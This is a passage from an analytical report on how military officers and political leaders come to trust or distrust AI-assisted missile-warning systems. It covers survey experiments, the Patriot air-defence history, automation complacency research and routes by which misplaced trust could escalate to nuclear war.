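That dispute remains open, but the experiment and the reports could both be accurate, because an operator in a war may have a queue of strikes to consider rather than the few a study participant sees. Shereshevsky himself worries about volume, and contrasts a human team that finds a hundred targets in a year with an AI that produces fifty a day. He also stresses that the experiment is a single study with clear limitations.

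### What senior American officers say they trust

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55, and future generals and admirals come from this group, so they resemble the commanders of a warning centre much more than cadets do. The survey used a conjoint experiment, which measures how much each feature of a product matters by having people rate a series of imaginary products whose features vary at random.

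Each officer read about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology to fight an equally strong opponent. The descriptions differed in nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision, degree of autonomy, regulation and effect on casualties. The officers rated their trust in the technology from strong distrust to strong trust, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

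| Feature | Lower average trust | Higher average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Moderate: 0.59 | Maximum: 0.70 |
| Autonomy | Full: 0.59 | Mixed human and machine control: 0.68 |
| Civilian casualties | Highest level: 0.47 | — |
| Purpose | — | Intelligence collection: 0.68 |
| Regulation | — | International: 0.67 |

Civilian deaths had the largest effect on trust. Raising them from the lowest to the highest level cut trust by 0.31, nearly three times the effect of precision. Trust did not depend on whether China, Russia or an ally had adopted the same technology, which slightly eases the concern that rivalry will make officers uncritical.

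Lushenko (2024) reported in an earlier article, *Trust but verify*, that service members question the merits of teaming up with machines. In the later paper, however, officers mildly trusted most versions of the technology, with most averages above the neutral point of 0.5, though they objected strongly to particular features. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but also accepted that AI was a big part of the future.

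The survey recorded attitudes, and nobody in it had to act on advice. Before rating each technology, the officers knew how it had performed, including how many civilians it had killed. But a warning officer has to decide whether to trust a report before anyone knows the outcome. Lushenko argues that such attitudes probably carry over between the battlefield and strategic decisions, but notes that the survey could not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a crisis.

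Another problem is that officers may take their standards from conventional weapons. One respondent wanted precision above 95 per cent for strike systems that leave no human to hold accountable. A missile-warning system that gave a false alarm on 5 per cent of days would produce about 18 false alarms a year.

### Experiments on nuclear decisions

In an experiment with 113 students, an AI system wrongly warned of a North Korean missile launch, and 31.4 per cent of the students who received the warning chose to strike first. The figure was 8.8 per cent among students without AI and 9.1 per cent among students who received the AI warning after seeing the system fail.

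These percentages come from very few people. The only straightforward way to get all three from 113 students is with groups of 35, 34 and 44, in which 11, 3 and 4 people struck. If those are the real group sizes, a simple 95 per cent interval for the difference between the AI group and the group without AI runs from about 5 to 41 percentage points. An effect is likely, but its size is very uncertain.

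No group heard the same false warning from a human adviser. The students might have reacted just as strongly to an intelligence officer, so their belief in the warning may have had little to do with AI. The Israeli experiments included a human comparison but had no known right answer, so neither study can answer the question the other leaves open.

An earlier failure by the AI system lowered the strike rate almost to the level without AI. But a lower strike rate after one false warning doesn't show whether students had become better at judging warnings or would have doubted a true one as well.

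The European Leadership Network, a think tank in London, has also held workshops on AI in nuclear decisions, where participants' trust depended on whether the AI confirmed what they already thought. Workshops don't measure error rates, and people who discuss a decision together influence one another. Still, the observation suggests that the same person may trust a system too much or too little depending on what it reports, which a single trust score would miss.

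### Believing the advice one already agrees with

A leader who already expects an attack is right to find an alarm more credible. Selective trust goes further, because the leader accepts the system's reports only when they match the leader's expectations and otherwise treats the system as unreliable.

The invented satellite catches 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If a leader in a severe crisis thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of an attack today, an alarm should raise that to 99.9 per cent. If the satellite reports nothing, the probability should fall to about 1 per cent, because the satellite misses only 1 per cent of attacks but is silent on nearly every day without one. A selectively trusting leader accepts an alarm in full but stays at 50 per cent when the satellite reports nothing, so its reports can only push the leader towards war.

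The leader can reasonably discount unwelcome reports to some degree. Suppose the leader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the enemy has blinded the satellite, and assumes that a blinded satellite always reports nothing. After a silent day, the chance that the satellite is blind rises to about 18 per cent, so the leader is right to trust it a little less. But the leader's estimate of the chance of an attack should still fall from 50 to about 10 per cent. Doubt about the satellite justifies a smaller change in that estimate, but the leader should leave it unchanged only if nearly certain that the satellite has failed.

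The aircraft experiments could not detect whether participants became more confident when the AI agreed with them, because the researchers recorded switches and participants normally kept their answers in those cases. In an American warning centre, such a rise in confidence could turn a medium-confidence report into a high-confidence one without changing anyone's view of what had happened. Researchers could measure the effect by asking participants for a probability before and after the advice.

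The Israeli results may show something similar. According to the reader's summary on Schneier's site, participants who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. This finding concerns approval in general and may have nothing to do with AI, but it suggests that people do not judge a recommendation to attack on the quality of the data alone.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement disappears once the choices and comparisons are side by side.

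| Experiment | What following the AI meant | What the researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| Nine-country survey | Changing an answer about an aircraft | Advice from a human, and participants' knowledge of AI |
| West Point | Changing an answer about an aircraft | The correct answer, and civilians |
| Israeli personnel | Approving a strike | Approval on a human analyst's information |
| War college officers | Nothing, since they only gave ratings | Ratings of other imaginary technologies |
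| Students | Believing a launch warning and perhaps striking first | Students without AI, and students who had seen it fail |

Higher stakes probably make people more cautious, but cautious people don't always reject an AI's advice. Israeli participants who rejected the AI's advice avoided killing civilians by mistake, while students who rejected the AI's warning risked absorbing a nuclear attack. Fear of a terrible error could therefore have made the Israeli participants averse to the AI's advice and the students more likely to believe it. The aircraft task is the poorest guide to how people behave when they are frightened, because wrong answers had no consequences for anyone.

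How far people trust AI advice seems to depend heavily on whether they can check it. Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could compare the aircraft with the guide and see that the AI was wrong. In the hardest rounds, a key feature was completely hidden. In the wider survey, people switched on AI advice slightly more often at the harder level, by about 3.5 percentage points. Participants also had to make their first judgement faster in some rounds, so the effects of time pressure and missing information are hard to separate. The Israeli participants accepted the AI more readily once they could see more of the evidence behind its advice.

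Different kinds of experience had different effects. In the nine-country survey, skill at the task made people less likely to switch, while knowledge of AI had a more complicated effect. Experience of the particular system failing had the most striking effect, though only among a few dozen students. The cadets were both more skilled and more knowledgeable about AI, so their performance cannot show which of the two a military should teach first.

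I expect that a single experiment would resolve much of this, but it would need to vary the source and the accuracy of the same warning and measure both belief and action.

 

### What carries over to a warning centre

A warning officer's work resembles the aircraft task in some ways, since the officer classifies an object from partial data within minutes, with advice from software. The West Point result is therefore mildly encouraging, because it suggests that people who know the task well can resist a machine's mistakes when they can check them. American officers did much the same in 1979 and 1980, when they checked NORAD's processed data against the sensors.

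However, a warning centre may lack the conditions that helped the cadets. Officers using fusion software that combines several sensors' readings into one score would be unable to verify its advice, like participants in the hardest rounds. Kahn and colleagues had good reason to exclude those rounds from their measure of automation bias, but those rounds most closely resemble a warning centre without access to the raw data.

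Warning software would also be right on nearly every ordinary day, whereas the experimental advisers were wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Officers who have seen a system make thousands of correct classifications may be less alert to a mistake than cadets who are new to it.

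The evidence also does not cover missed attacks. Participants in the aircraft experiments could revise an answer only after receiving advice, so Kahn and colleagues could not measure errors of omission, such as overlooking a launch that the software had filtered out.

The participants' age and rank also matter, though less than these differences in the task. Cadets have never run a watch or answered to a general for a wrong report. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with sergeants, officers from other services, and mid- and late-career officers.

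### What carries over to a head of government

A president or prime minister has less in common with any of these participants. Leaders rarely practise the decision, don't see enough similar cases to learn how reliable the system is, and may have strong views about the adversary before the alarm. The workshops' observation about agreeable advice is therefore more relevant to them than the cadets' error rate, though the workshops are weaker evidence.

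Leaders might also never learn that the advice came from a machine. In the American procedure, the STRATCOM commander briefs the President, so the President would hear an algorithm's assessment in a senior officer's words. The Israeli personnel were warier of information labelled as coming from an AI system than of information from human intelligence officers. If that wariness is useful, it can help the President only if the briefing says that the assessment came from an AI system. Otherwise, a president who is sceptical of AI could accept a machine's mistake because a trusted general repeated it, and an officer could pass the mistake on, expecting the President to question it.

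## How do beliefs about a new warning system form, and is early adoption the most dangerous time?

People form an opinion of a warning system long before it reports an attack, in ways that differ between levels of command. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* presents Michael Horowitz's theory that users expect too much of a new technology, then too little, and only later the right amount. If this is right, the early years are the most dangerous. The theory has some support, but the history of the Patriot air-defence system and laboratory research on reliable machines suggest that overtrust can also grow after years of good performance.

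The tests of Horowitz's theory come from air defence, a survey experiment on identifying aircraft, and studies of other kinds of automation. None of the evidence comes from nuclear warning, and Horowitz thinks it is too early to make even a weak empirical claim about AI and strategic stability.

### What each level of command learns from

Operators learn mainly from daily use. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, writes that crews must learn through experience when they can trust a system and when they need to look more closely. He complains that the US Army moves crews to other jobs before they become truly proficient.

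First impressions can also persist after a system's reliability changes. In an experiment described in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, the automation's initial reliability affected how much people trusted it, but their trust did not follow later changes in reliability, even though they received immediate feedback on their own performance. An officer whose first months with a system go well might therefore keep trusting it after a change makes it less reliable.

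Operators sometimes rely on machines they don't trust. *Understanding Is Key* describes research in which participants running a simulated pasteurisation plant used unreliable automation when they could not manage the plant by hand. Warning officers are always in that position, because nobody can watch missile fields on the other side of the world unaided. Their continued use of a system is therefore weak evidence that they trust it.

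Commanders seldom operate the system, so they depend on test reports, exercises and readiness figures. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot training consisted largely of rote drills, and the Army treated success in them as proof that a crew was ready for duty. A commander who watches only scripted exercises sees the crew and the software at their best. Hawley reports that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of later software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script.

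Test results can also arrive too late to be useful. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that accidents are more likely when developers hear from military operators only during final testing, when the basic design can no longer be changed. By then a commander can do little except accept the flaws or delay the system.

Political leaders are even further removed from the warning system. Horowitz and Kahn distinguish trust, which comes from shared experience, from confidence, which can rest on faith in the programmers, the testers and the evaluation process. A president's belief in a warning system is almost entirely confidence, and it depends on who gives the briefing. In *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, Rose McDermott warns that leaders whose power is personal surround themselves with loyalists instead of competent technical advisers. The people selling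 or promoting a technology may also be too optimistic. McDermott writes that contractors and military supporters of the V-22 Osprey aircraft were quite overconfident about its performance. After crashes that killed more than sixty people, early promoters still argued that the problems could be overcome.

Leaders also read the news and use AI products themselves. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, notes that a Google model reached gold-medal level in an international programming contest in September 2025 and that reports of such feats have become routine. Such a result doesn't show that a different program can tell a missile from sunlight on clouds. Horowitz hopes that everyday familiarity with algorithms will make expectations more realistic, and a leader who has caught a chatbot inventing facts may well become more careful. But the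 leader could also learn the wrong lesson, because a sensor program makes different mistakes and shows them as a track on a screen, with no text that might reveal the error.

### How uncertainty disappears on the way up

Suppose a program estimates an 85 per cent probability that a heat source is a missile, with a note that its training data included few examples from similar weather. The duty officer has to report confidence as none, medium or high, and chooses high. The commander tells the President that the warning teams have high confidence in an attack. An adviser who joins the call late hears that "the system has detected a launch".

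Each person passed on a fair summary of what they heard. But the note about the weather was lost at the first step, because the report had no place for it, and the 15 per cent chance of error was lost soon afterwards. If "high" means anything above 80 per cent, it covers both odds of 4 to 1 and odds of 999 to 1, so a leader who would launch only above 90 per cent cannot tell from that word whether the threshold has been met.

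Test reports can lose detail in the same way. In a hypothetical case, "The software detected 99 per cent of simulated attacks from known bases in clear conditions" may become "99 per cent detection" in a commander's summary and "it works" in a briefing for ministers. A minister who hears only the last version doesn't know that there were conditions to ask about. This can happen without anyone being dishonest or unusually careless.

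### Expecting too much, then too little

Horowitz adapts his theory from the Gartner hype cycle, a model used in business in which enthusiasm for a technology peaks, collapses into disappointment and then recovers to a realistic level.

| Period | Expectations and performance | Main error | Horowitz's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Expectations are too high | Following a machine that is wrong | Drivers who follow a phone's map off a bridge |
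| Trust gap | Expectations are too low | Rejecting a machine that works | Civil War rifles, drones |
| Calibration | Expectations roughly match performance | Fewest errors of either kind | — |

Breech-loading and repeating rifles were mature by the start of the American Civil War, but leading Union generals preferred the muzzle-loaders they knew. Research that Horowitz cites found that the delay in adopting the newer rifles probably hurt the army's performance. The generals may have had other reasons too, such as the supply of ammunition. The drone example is less ambiguous. In survey research, soldiers who needed air support preferred an aircraft with a pilot on board to a drone, even when the two had identical capabilities, so performance could not explain the preference.

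In early warning, overconfident militaries might give detection tasks to immature algorithms. They might also overestimate their own ability to track an enemy's forces and take more risks in a crisis. Horowitz thinks AI is most likely to damage strategic stability when militaries are overconfident in these ways. The trust gap is also dangerous, because faster software could give leaders time to discover that an alarm is false, and officers who reject the software lose that time.

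Hype by itself does no harm to strategic stability. If a technology disappoints people before any military fields it, nobody relies on it in a crisis. An accident after fielding can turn officials against the technology as a whole, instead of just the faulty version, and set adoption back. Horowitz calls this "adoption backsliding" and suggests that such disappointment was a major cause of the "AI winters", periods when investment in AI research fell sharply.

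### Which governments would take the risk?

Horowitz thinks that whether a government uses immature AI in its nuclear forces depends mainly on its confidence in its second-strike capability. A state that is sure it can retaliate has little reason to accept an unreliable system for a few minutes' advantage. He contrasts American caution with Russian interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, such as the Poseidon underwater drone. In 2016 the general in charge of American nuclear bombers said of the planned B-21, "I like the man in the loop". North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be more tempted to automate. If this is right, the states least able to wait out a false alarm would also be the first to depend on unproven software, though Horowitz treats the matter as an open empirical question.

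Regime type could make a state more or less willing to adopt AI. An autocrat may not want to hand any power to a machine, but may also fear that soldiers will disobey a nuclear order or turn against the regime. Horowitz thinks this fear could eventually lead autocrats to embrace AI. McDermott's point about loyalist advisers makes this more worrying, because they might never tell the autocrat that the system doesn't work.

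Horowitz sees the greatest risk when technical progress is moderate, because people are then enthusiastic enough to deploy an algorithm that still has serious safety problems. Faster progress could remove flaws before they cause accidents, while slower progress would leave militaries unwilling to field the systems.

Beliefs about accidents also matter. According to sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory, some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways. A leader who thinks luck prevented accidental war during the Cold War should regard any added complexity as dangerous, while one who credits skill and planning will find the risk more manageable. The record of false alarms is too short to show which view is right.

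### Does a little knowledge make people overconfident?

Horowitz supports the idea of early overconfidence with the nine-country aircraft survey, in which people with a moderate background in AI changed their answers on AI advice more often than people with very little or a great deal. The pattern was strongest for familiarity, meaning having heard or read about AI. The estimated probability of switching was 19 per cent for the least familiar people, peaked at 29 per cent and fell to 22 per cent for the most familiar. The corresponding figures for scores on a short quiz about AI were 22, 25 and 16 per cent. The familiarity results are relevant to political leaders, who mostly know AI from conversation and the news.

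The curve for overall background is less dramatic than it looks. Overall background combines familiarity, knowledge and experience on a scale from 0 to 1, and the published coefficients put the curve's peak at about 0.42. Roughly three-quarters of participants scored below 0.31, so the model predicts that more background would have made most participants more likely to switch. The raw averages peak lower, around the average participant's score. The 16 per cent estimate for people with the most background seems to be a prediction for a perfect score, which nobody had. At the highest score in the published summary, 0.86, the coefficients give about 19 per cent, close to the 20 per cent for people with no background.

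The survey also compared different people at a single point in time, while Horowitz's theory describes how the same community changes over time. Complete beginners were among the more sceptical participants, as Horowitz and Kahn had predicted. A force with no experience of AI might therefore start out distrustful and become overconfident only after learning a little, which is later than the theory implies.

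Horowitz and Kahn attribute the curve to the Dunning-Kruger effect, but overrating oneself can also reduce reliance on a machine. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), He, Kuiper and Gadiraju found that people who overestimated their performance relied less on AI, and that people who underestimated themselves relied on it more appropriately and did better. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), which puts the number of participants at 249, cites the experiment as evidence that people working with AI can misjudge themselves in either direction.

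The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of overconfidence. People may trust AI too much if they overrate their understanding of it, and too little if they overrate their own judgement of the task. A head of government could make both mistakes, admiring AI in general but dismissing a report that conflicts with their instincts. McDermott thinks successful leaders are especially likely to trust their instincts, because those instincts seem to have brought them to power.

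### Patriot became more dangerous after it seemed to succeed

When the US Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode, in which the system fires unless somebody stops it. Engineers had adapted that mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, where there were many more aircraft and ambiguous objects, and early studies that Hawley worked on indicated that its software handled unusual situations badly.

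This caution did not last. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because the missiles left too little time for manual control. Hawley said the Army came home "very full of itself regarding Patriot and its capabilities". But *Machine Failing* discusses Patriot's failure to intercept a Scud, and Hawley heard of near misses with friendly aircraft. The apparent success still led people to trust the automatic mode, and the Army then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. Hawley described the dangers in an unpublished paper in 1992. After Patriot shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, a specialist on the Army's investigation told him that he had predicted everything in it.

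The shootdowns came 19 years after the system was first fielded, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the earliest period is the most dangerous. One could reasonably defend the theory by arguing that shooting down ballistic missiles was a new function, added in upgrades from 1988, so 1991 was still early. But in that case, a system's age is a poor guide to how well its users understand what it now does.

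The Army lost trust much faster. After the first shootdown, commanders told crews to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could check again before firing. On 2 April, interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so a ready launcher fired. Hawley believes the interceptor searched for a missile that did not exist and found a US Navy jet instead. The officer either did not know what the order would do or forgot under pressure, so distrust of the system did not prevent the mistake.

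The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missile attacks often leave no time to get permission, so Hawley believes the rule took Patriot "out of the fight". No more missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

A government could not withdraw a warning system so easily, because it would still need to know whether missiles were coming. Without the satellites, it would have to wait for radar or rely more on intelligence about the enemy's intentions.

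### Reliable machines and inattentive people

Lyell and Coiera's review found more automation bias with consistently accurate aids, which is consistent with other research. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems and affects both experts and novices. In one experiment it describes, people caught more of a machine's failures when the machine was less reliable, though they still did worse than people working without one. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of an error. The authors also doubt that anyone can maintain efficient attention for hours while waiting for a rare event.

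*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that operators become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention. In medicine, *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch an error when the system is usually reliable, they have several things to do and their shift is ending. People are reportedly most likely to accept a machine's advice when it classifies a case as normal. In a warning centre, the corresponding error would be a missed attack.

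Complacency can cancel the benefit of better software. If a system gives a false alarm on a fraction f of days, and officers catch a fraction c of those alarms, uncaught false alarms occur on f × (1 − c) of days. Suppose the system gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000 and officers catch 99 per cent of them. On average, they miss one every 100,000 days. Now suppose an upgrade cuts false alarms to one day in 10,000, but the officers relax and catch only 90 per cent. They still miss one every 100,000 days. If they catch only 80 per cent, they miss one every 50,000 days, twice as often as before the upgrade.

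Not every study finds this effect. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, participants trusted a more reliable aid more and accepted more of its correct advice, but there was no evidence overall that they accepted more of its wrong advice. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people often underestimate imperfect automation, perhaps because they expect it to be perfect and give too much weight to each mistake. The frequency of mistakes may explain part of the disagreement. People who regularly see a machine fail can trust it too little, while people who almost never see it fail stop checking it. People would then distrust a new warning system with frequent false alarms and become complacent about a mature one, roughly the reverse of the order in Horowitz's theory.

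In the 2023 version of the aircraft paper, Horowitz and Kahn wrote that a mature technology ends in "overconfidence (albeit a more stable one)". Horowitz now proposes that the final stage is calibrated, but the complacency research fits the earlier description better.

### Learning without attacks

Horowitz's third period depends on knowledge and experience, but people learn little from experience unless they find out when they were wrong. McDermott gives the example of weather forecasters, who are good at predicting rain in the short term because they make frequent forecasts and soon learn the result. They do less well with hurricanes and tornadoes, which are rarer. There have been very few nuclear crises to learn from.

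Routine launches give warning officers some feedback, but quiet days cannot show whether the system would recognise an attack. If two systems have the same false-alarm rate, but one catches 99 per cent of attacks and the other catches none, they are equally likely to report nothing on a day without an attack. The likelihood ratio between them is therefore 1, and even thirty quiet years should not change anyone's belief about which system they have. In practice, those years would probably make most people more confident in the system.

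Software updates make matters worse by changing the system that people have learned about. If engineers retrain a model every year, and each version has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a false alarm on any day, about 69 per cent of versions will go the whole year without one. Most officers would never see the current version give a false alarm, so they would judge it by its predecessors, and the feedback experiment suggests that trust formed early may not adjust. Kahn and colleagues recommend keeping a system's design consistent across upgrades and making any departure clear to existing users. This is easier for a display than for what a neural network has learned, because even the engineers may be unable to describe how that has changed.

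### Military caution and a little distrust

In response to the more alarming predictions, Horowitz asks why a military would automate early warning before the technology was ready. Officers want their systems to work and want to control their most destructive weapons, so they have good reasons to train operators against automation bias. Kahn adds that armed forces can control their users more than companies can, through testing, doctrine and training. In its F/A-18 manual, the US Navy instructs pilots to stay "out of the loop" during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the correct angle and manual correction makes a crash more likely. Pilots are required to rely on the computer, so their individual feelings about computers hardly matter.

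The Navy can set that rule with confidence because it sees catapult launches succeed or fail. Nobody has comparable evidence for a rule about when to believe a warning of a large nuclear attack. The Army began with sensible restrictions on Patriot but abandoned them after a war that seemed to go well, so military caution probably delays the dangerous period more reliably than it prevents it.

Horowitz also suggests that a small trust gap might be useful in missile warning as a hedge against automation bias. Suppose an officer treats reports from the invented satellite in the earlier examples as only half as strong as they really are. In a crisis with a base rate of one attack in 1,000 days, an alarm would raise the officer's estimate of the chance of an attack to 33 per cent instead of 50. If the officer already thought an attack was as likely as not, silence from the satellite would lower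 the estimate to 2 per cent instead of 1. Mild distrust therefore makes the officer noticeably less ready to believe an alarm, but only slightly more worried that the satellite has missed an attack.

This works only while the distrust stays mild and applies equally to alarms and to silence. People also find it difficult to stay wary all the time, according to Hawley, who admires organisations that maintain "intelligent wariness", such as the crews of nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier decks. An officer who does stay wary still needs another way to check whether the missiles are real.

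## How could misplaced trust lead to escalation?

Misplaced trust in a warning system starts a war only if somebody acts on it. As the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) wrote in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." That decision could result from a spiral of alerts, less careful human checking, false confidence in the ability to track a rival's missiles, deception, or too little trust in a correct reading.

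None of these five routes has ever led to nuclear war, so the evidence for them comes from game theory, some Cold War history, war games, and a survey experiment with British members of parliament (MPs) and citizens. The links between steps therefore rest mostly on argument.

### Each side fears the other's fear

Suppose State A's warning software falsely reports a launch, officers believe it, and A's leaders send bomber crews to their aircraft and mobile missiles out of their garages. State B sees these movements but doesn't know about the false alarm. B puts its own forces on alert, and A takes this as confirmation of the alarm.

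An alarm can lead to escalation even if no one fully believes it. Putting forces on alert is much less dangerous than launching by mistake, so even a low probability of attack can justify an alert. According to Horowitz and colleagues, Petrov, who reported the 1983 alarm as false, put the odds that it was real at 50/50.

A's mistake is to forget that it caused B's alert. If B is 100 times as likely to go on alert before an attack as on an ordinary day, and the base rate is one attack in 1,000 days, an unexplained alert raises the chance of an attack to about 9 per cent. An alarm from the invented satellite would then raise it to 99 per cent. But if B nearly always answers A's alerts with its own, B's alert is almost no evidence of an attack, and the same alarm should raise A's estimate to only about 50 per cent. Software that predicts attacks could make this mistake too, if engineers trained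 it on years in which A never went on alert itself. The purpose of an alert is also hard to judge. Horowitz and colleagues point out that a state preparing to strike first may look much like one preparing to launch under attack.

Schelling (1958) asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* whether fear of this kind could drive two rational rivals to war. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) gives the example of an armed householder and an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may do so because he expects the other to shoot first.

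In his basic model, peace is worth 1 to each side and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. A successful surprise attack is worth h to the attacker and −h to the victim. Let p be the probability that the rival attacks for reasons of its own, such as irrationality. Waiting is worth (1 − p) − p × h on average, and attacking is worth (1 − p) × h, so attacking is better when:

p > 1 − h

This is equivalent to the threshold for acting on an alarm, F / (F + M). The loss from attacking by mistake is F = 1 − h, and the loss from failing to attack when the rival does is M = h. If h is 0.5, each side prefers peace as long as it thinks the chance that the other will attack is below 50 per cent.

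In this version, the two sides' fear of each other does not spiral. If each side has a 20 per cent chance of attacking irrationally, both can see that neither has a reason to strike first, so their fear adds nothing to the original risk. If the chance is 80 per cent, both attack at once.

In Schelling's analysis, imperfect warning systems can produce a spiral even if both sides act rationally at every step. Each side can make its system more sensitive to miss fewer attacks, but this causes more false alarms, and a false alarm may provoke retaliation for an attack that never happened. When one side becomes more afraid, it accepts weaker evidence of an attack. It is then more likely to attack by mistake, which gives the other side a good reason to accept weaker evidence too.

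The stronger these reactions are, the more the risk of a mistaken attack grows. Suppose, as a simplified example, that each side starts with a 1 per cent risk of attacking by mistake, then adds half of the risk it sees in the other. The two risks settle at 2 per cent. If each side adds nine-tenths of the other's risk, they settle at 10 per cent, and if each adds all of it, they keep rising. Leaders who trust their software too much are likely to react more strongly, because they expect few false alarms and so see little harm in a more sensitive setting.

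Schelling acknowledged that A could instead have less to gain from attacking if B's more sensitive system also makes B harder to surprise. His model shows that a spiral is possible, but it contains no data on how strongly real governments react.

The Soviet war scare is a partial example. Horowitz and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which biased intelligence went into the VRYAN computer program, whose assessments reinforced Soviet leaders' fears. Moscow then allegedly raised the readiness of some forces during a NATO exercise in 1983. No war followed, and the extent of the leaders' fear is disputed.

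The spiral is easiest to stop before the first alert, as American officers nearly did in 1980 when they found that the sensors contradicted the display. Stopping it is much harder once both sides are on alert. Schelling expected false alarms to be more likely then, and each side would be well placed to attack if the other stood down first.

### Fewer officers and shorter checks

When a system works well for years, commanders have a reason to check it less. They might cut the night shift from three officers to one, or let the software close routine alerts by itself. The remaining officers then get less practice, and fewer people are available to telephone the sensor sites when a convincing false alarm arrives.

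If three officers each independently caught 90 per cent of false alarms, only one false alarm in 1,000 would get past all three, compared with one in ten for an officer working alone. Real colleagues influence one another and look at the same data, so removing two of them would probably still let more false alarms through, but the increase would be smaller than this.

Shorter checks have a similar effect. Under Barrett and colleagues' assumptions about low-level alarms, seven minutes of checking leaves about 14 per cent of them unresolved, and three and a half minutes leaves about 37 per cent. Halving the time does no harm if new software lets officers resolve alarms twice as fast. But commanders who overestimate the software may cut more time than it saves.

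The closest real case is the Patriot air-defence system. After the system's apparent success in 1991, the US Army assigned less experienced crews to it. Horowitz and colleagues report that Army investigators later found a culture of "trusting the system without question", and warn that people who rely on automation can lose the skills they need to take over from it. Patriot is only a proxy for nuclear warning, but both face pressure on staff budgets and training time.

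This route is slow, which makes it relatively easy to stop. Somebody has to approve the cuts in peacetime, and a government can reverse them. However, the cuts may look harmless for decades, until a convincing false alarm arrives.

### Believing that every missile has been found

Too much trust in software that tracks missiles and submarines could tempt a government to strike first.

If a rival has 50 mobile launchers and an AI system locates each one with 99 per cent probability, the system has about a 61 per cent chance of locating all 50, assuming its errors are independent. A leader who trusts that figure and thinks war is coming anyway might be tempted to strike first. But if the true probability for each launcher is 95 per cent, the chance of locating all 50 is only 8 per cent, and the system misses two or three launchers on average.

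The leader would have trouble checking the figure, because the rival won't reveal where its launchers were. The errors also might not be independent. If the rival builds one decoy that fools the software, copies of it will probably work too.

The rival may also overreact to tracking that doesn't work. Horowitz and colleagues think AI is more likely to be seen as making nuclear forces easier to strike than to actually make them so. A government that fears for its launchers may scatter them, prepare to fire on warning of an attack, or let junior officers fire if the leadership dies. These steps help its forces survive or retaliate, but they can also make a mistaken launch more likely, and the other side may take the scattering for preparation to attack.

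Such a rival is difficult to calm. A state may not want to admit that its tracking software is poor, and its rival may not believe the admission. Schelling argued that a state can benefit from visibly limiting its own ability to achieve surprise, or even from paying to improve its enemy's warning system. He compared this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault, and argued that if one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it.

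This path to escalation is based on argument about how leaders would react, because continuous tracking of this quality is still hypothetical. Leaders on either side could also stop the escalation by refusing to act on a map they cannot verify.

### Deception and corrupted data

A rival could interfere with the data a warning system receives, or manipulate its training data so that the software learns the wrong thing. Horowitz and colleagues call the second method "data poisoning". Officers might not notice the problem until the software had to assess the kind of event it had learned to misjudge.

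A rival planning an attack would normally want the early-warning system to show nothing. It has little reason to fake an attack, since the victim might retaliate. But a third party might have a reason to fake one. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) warn in *Delegating Destruction* that a government or group could hack an automated nuclear system to start a war between its enemies.

Interference for conventional purposes could also cause a nuclear crisis. For example, to hide its aircraft, a rival might jam a satellite that the victim also uses for nuclear warning. The victim could then conclude, as NORAD was prepared to do in the Cold War, that the rival was blinding it before a first strike.

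War games provide some evidence about what people do with such opportunities. Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop* (2025) describes experiments by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer with military officers, government officials and academics. Many players who could exploit a weakness in their opponent's NC3 chose to do so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. Schwartz and Horowitz do not give the rate for groups without an exploit, so those figures alone do not show that having one caused the attacks. Players in a game also have much less to lose than real leaders.

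Governments can limit the damage by keeping sensors and their data separate. An attacker would then have to fool two different sensors in a consistent way. If all the data pass through one fusion program before anyone sees them, corrupting that program may be enough. Even then, officers could stop the error if they could see the unprocessed data.

### Leaders who no longer believe the system

If leaders discover that somebody has tampered with an early warning system, they may stop believing it even when it correctly shows no attack, and may then strike first out of fear. A rival might achieve the same effect just by claiming to have broken in.

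But leaders sometimes have good reason to doubt a system that shows no attack. If a leader thinks an attack is as likely as not, and the system catches only half of attacks, the lack of a warning should lower that estimate only to about 33 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the invented satellite. Horowitz and colleagues reported in 2019 that Chinese officials worried more about missing a sudden, stealthy attack on their nuclear forces than about false alarms. If the sensors really do miss that many attacks, leaders need better sensors more than greater trust in them.

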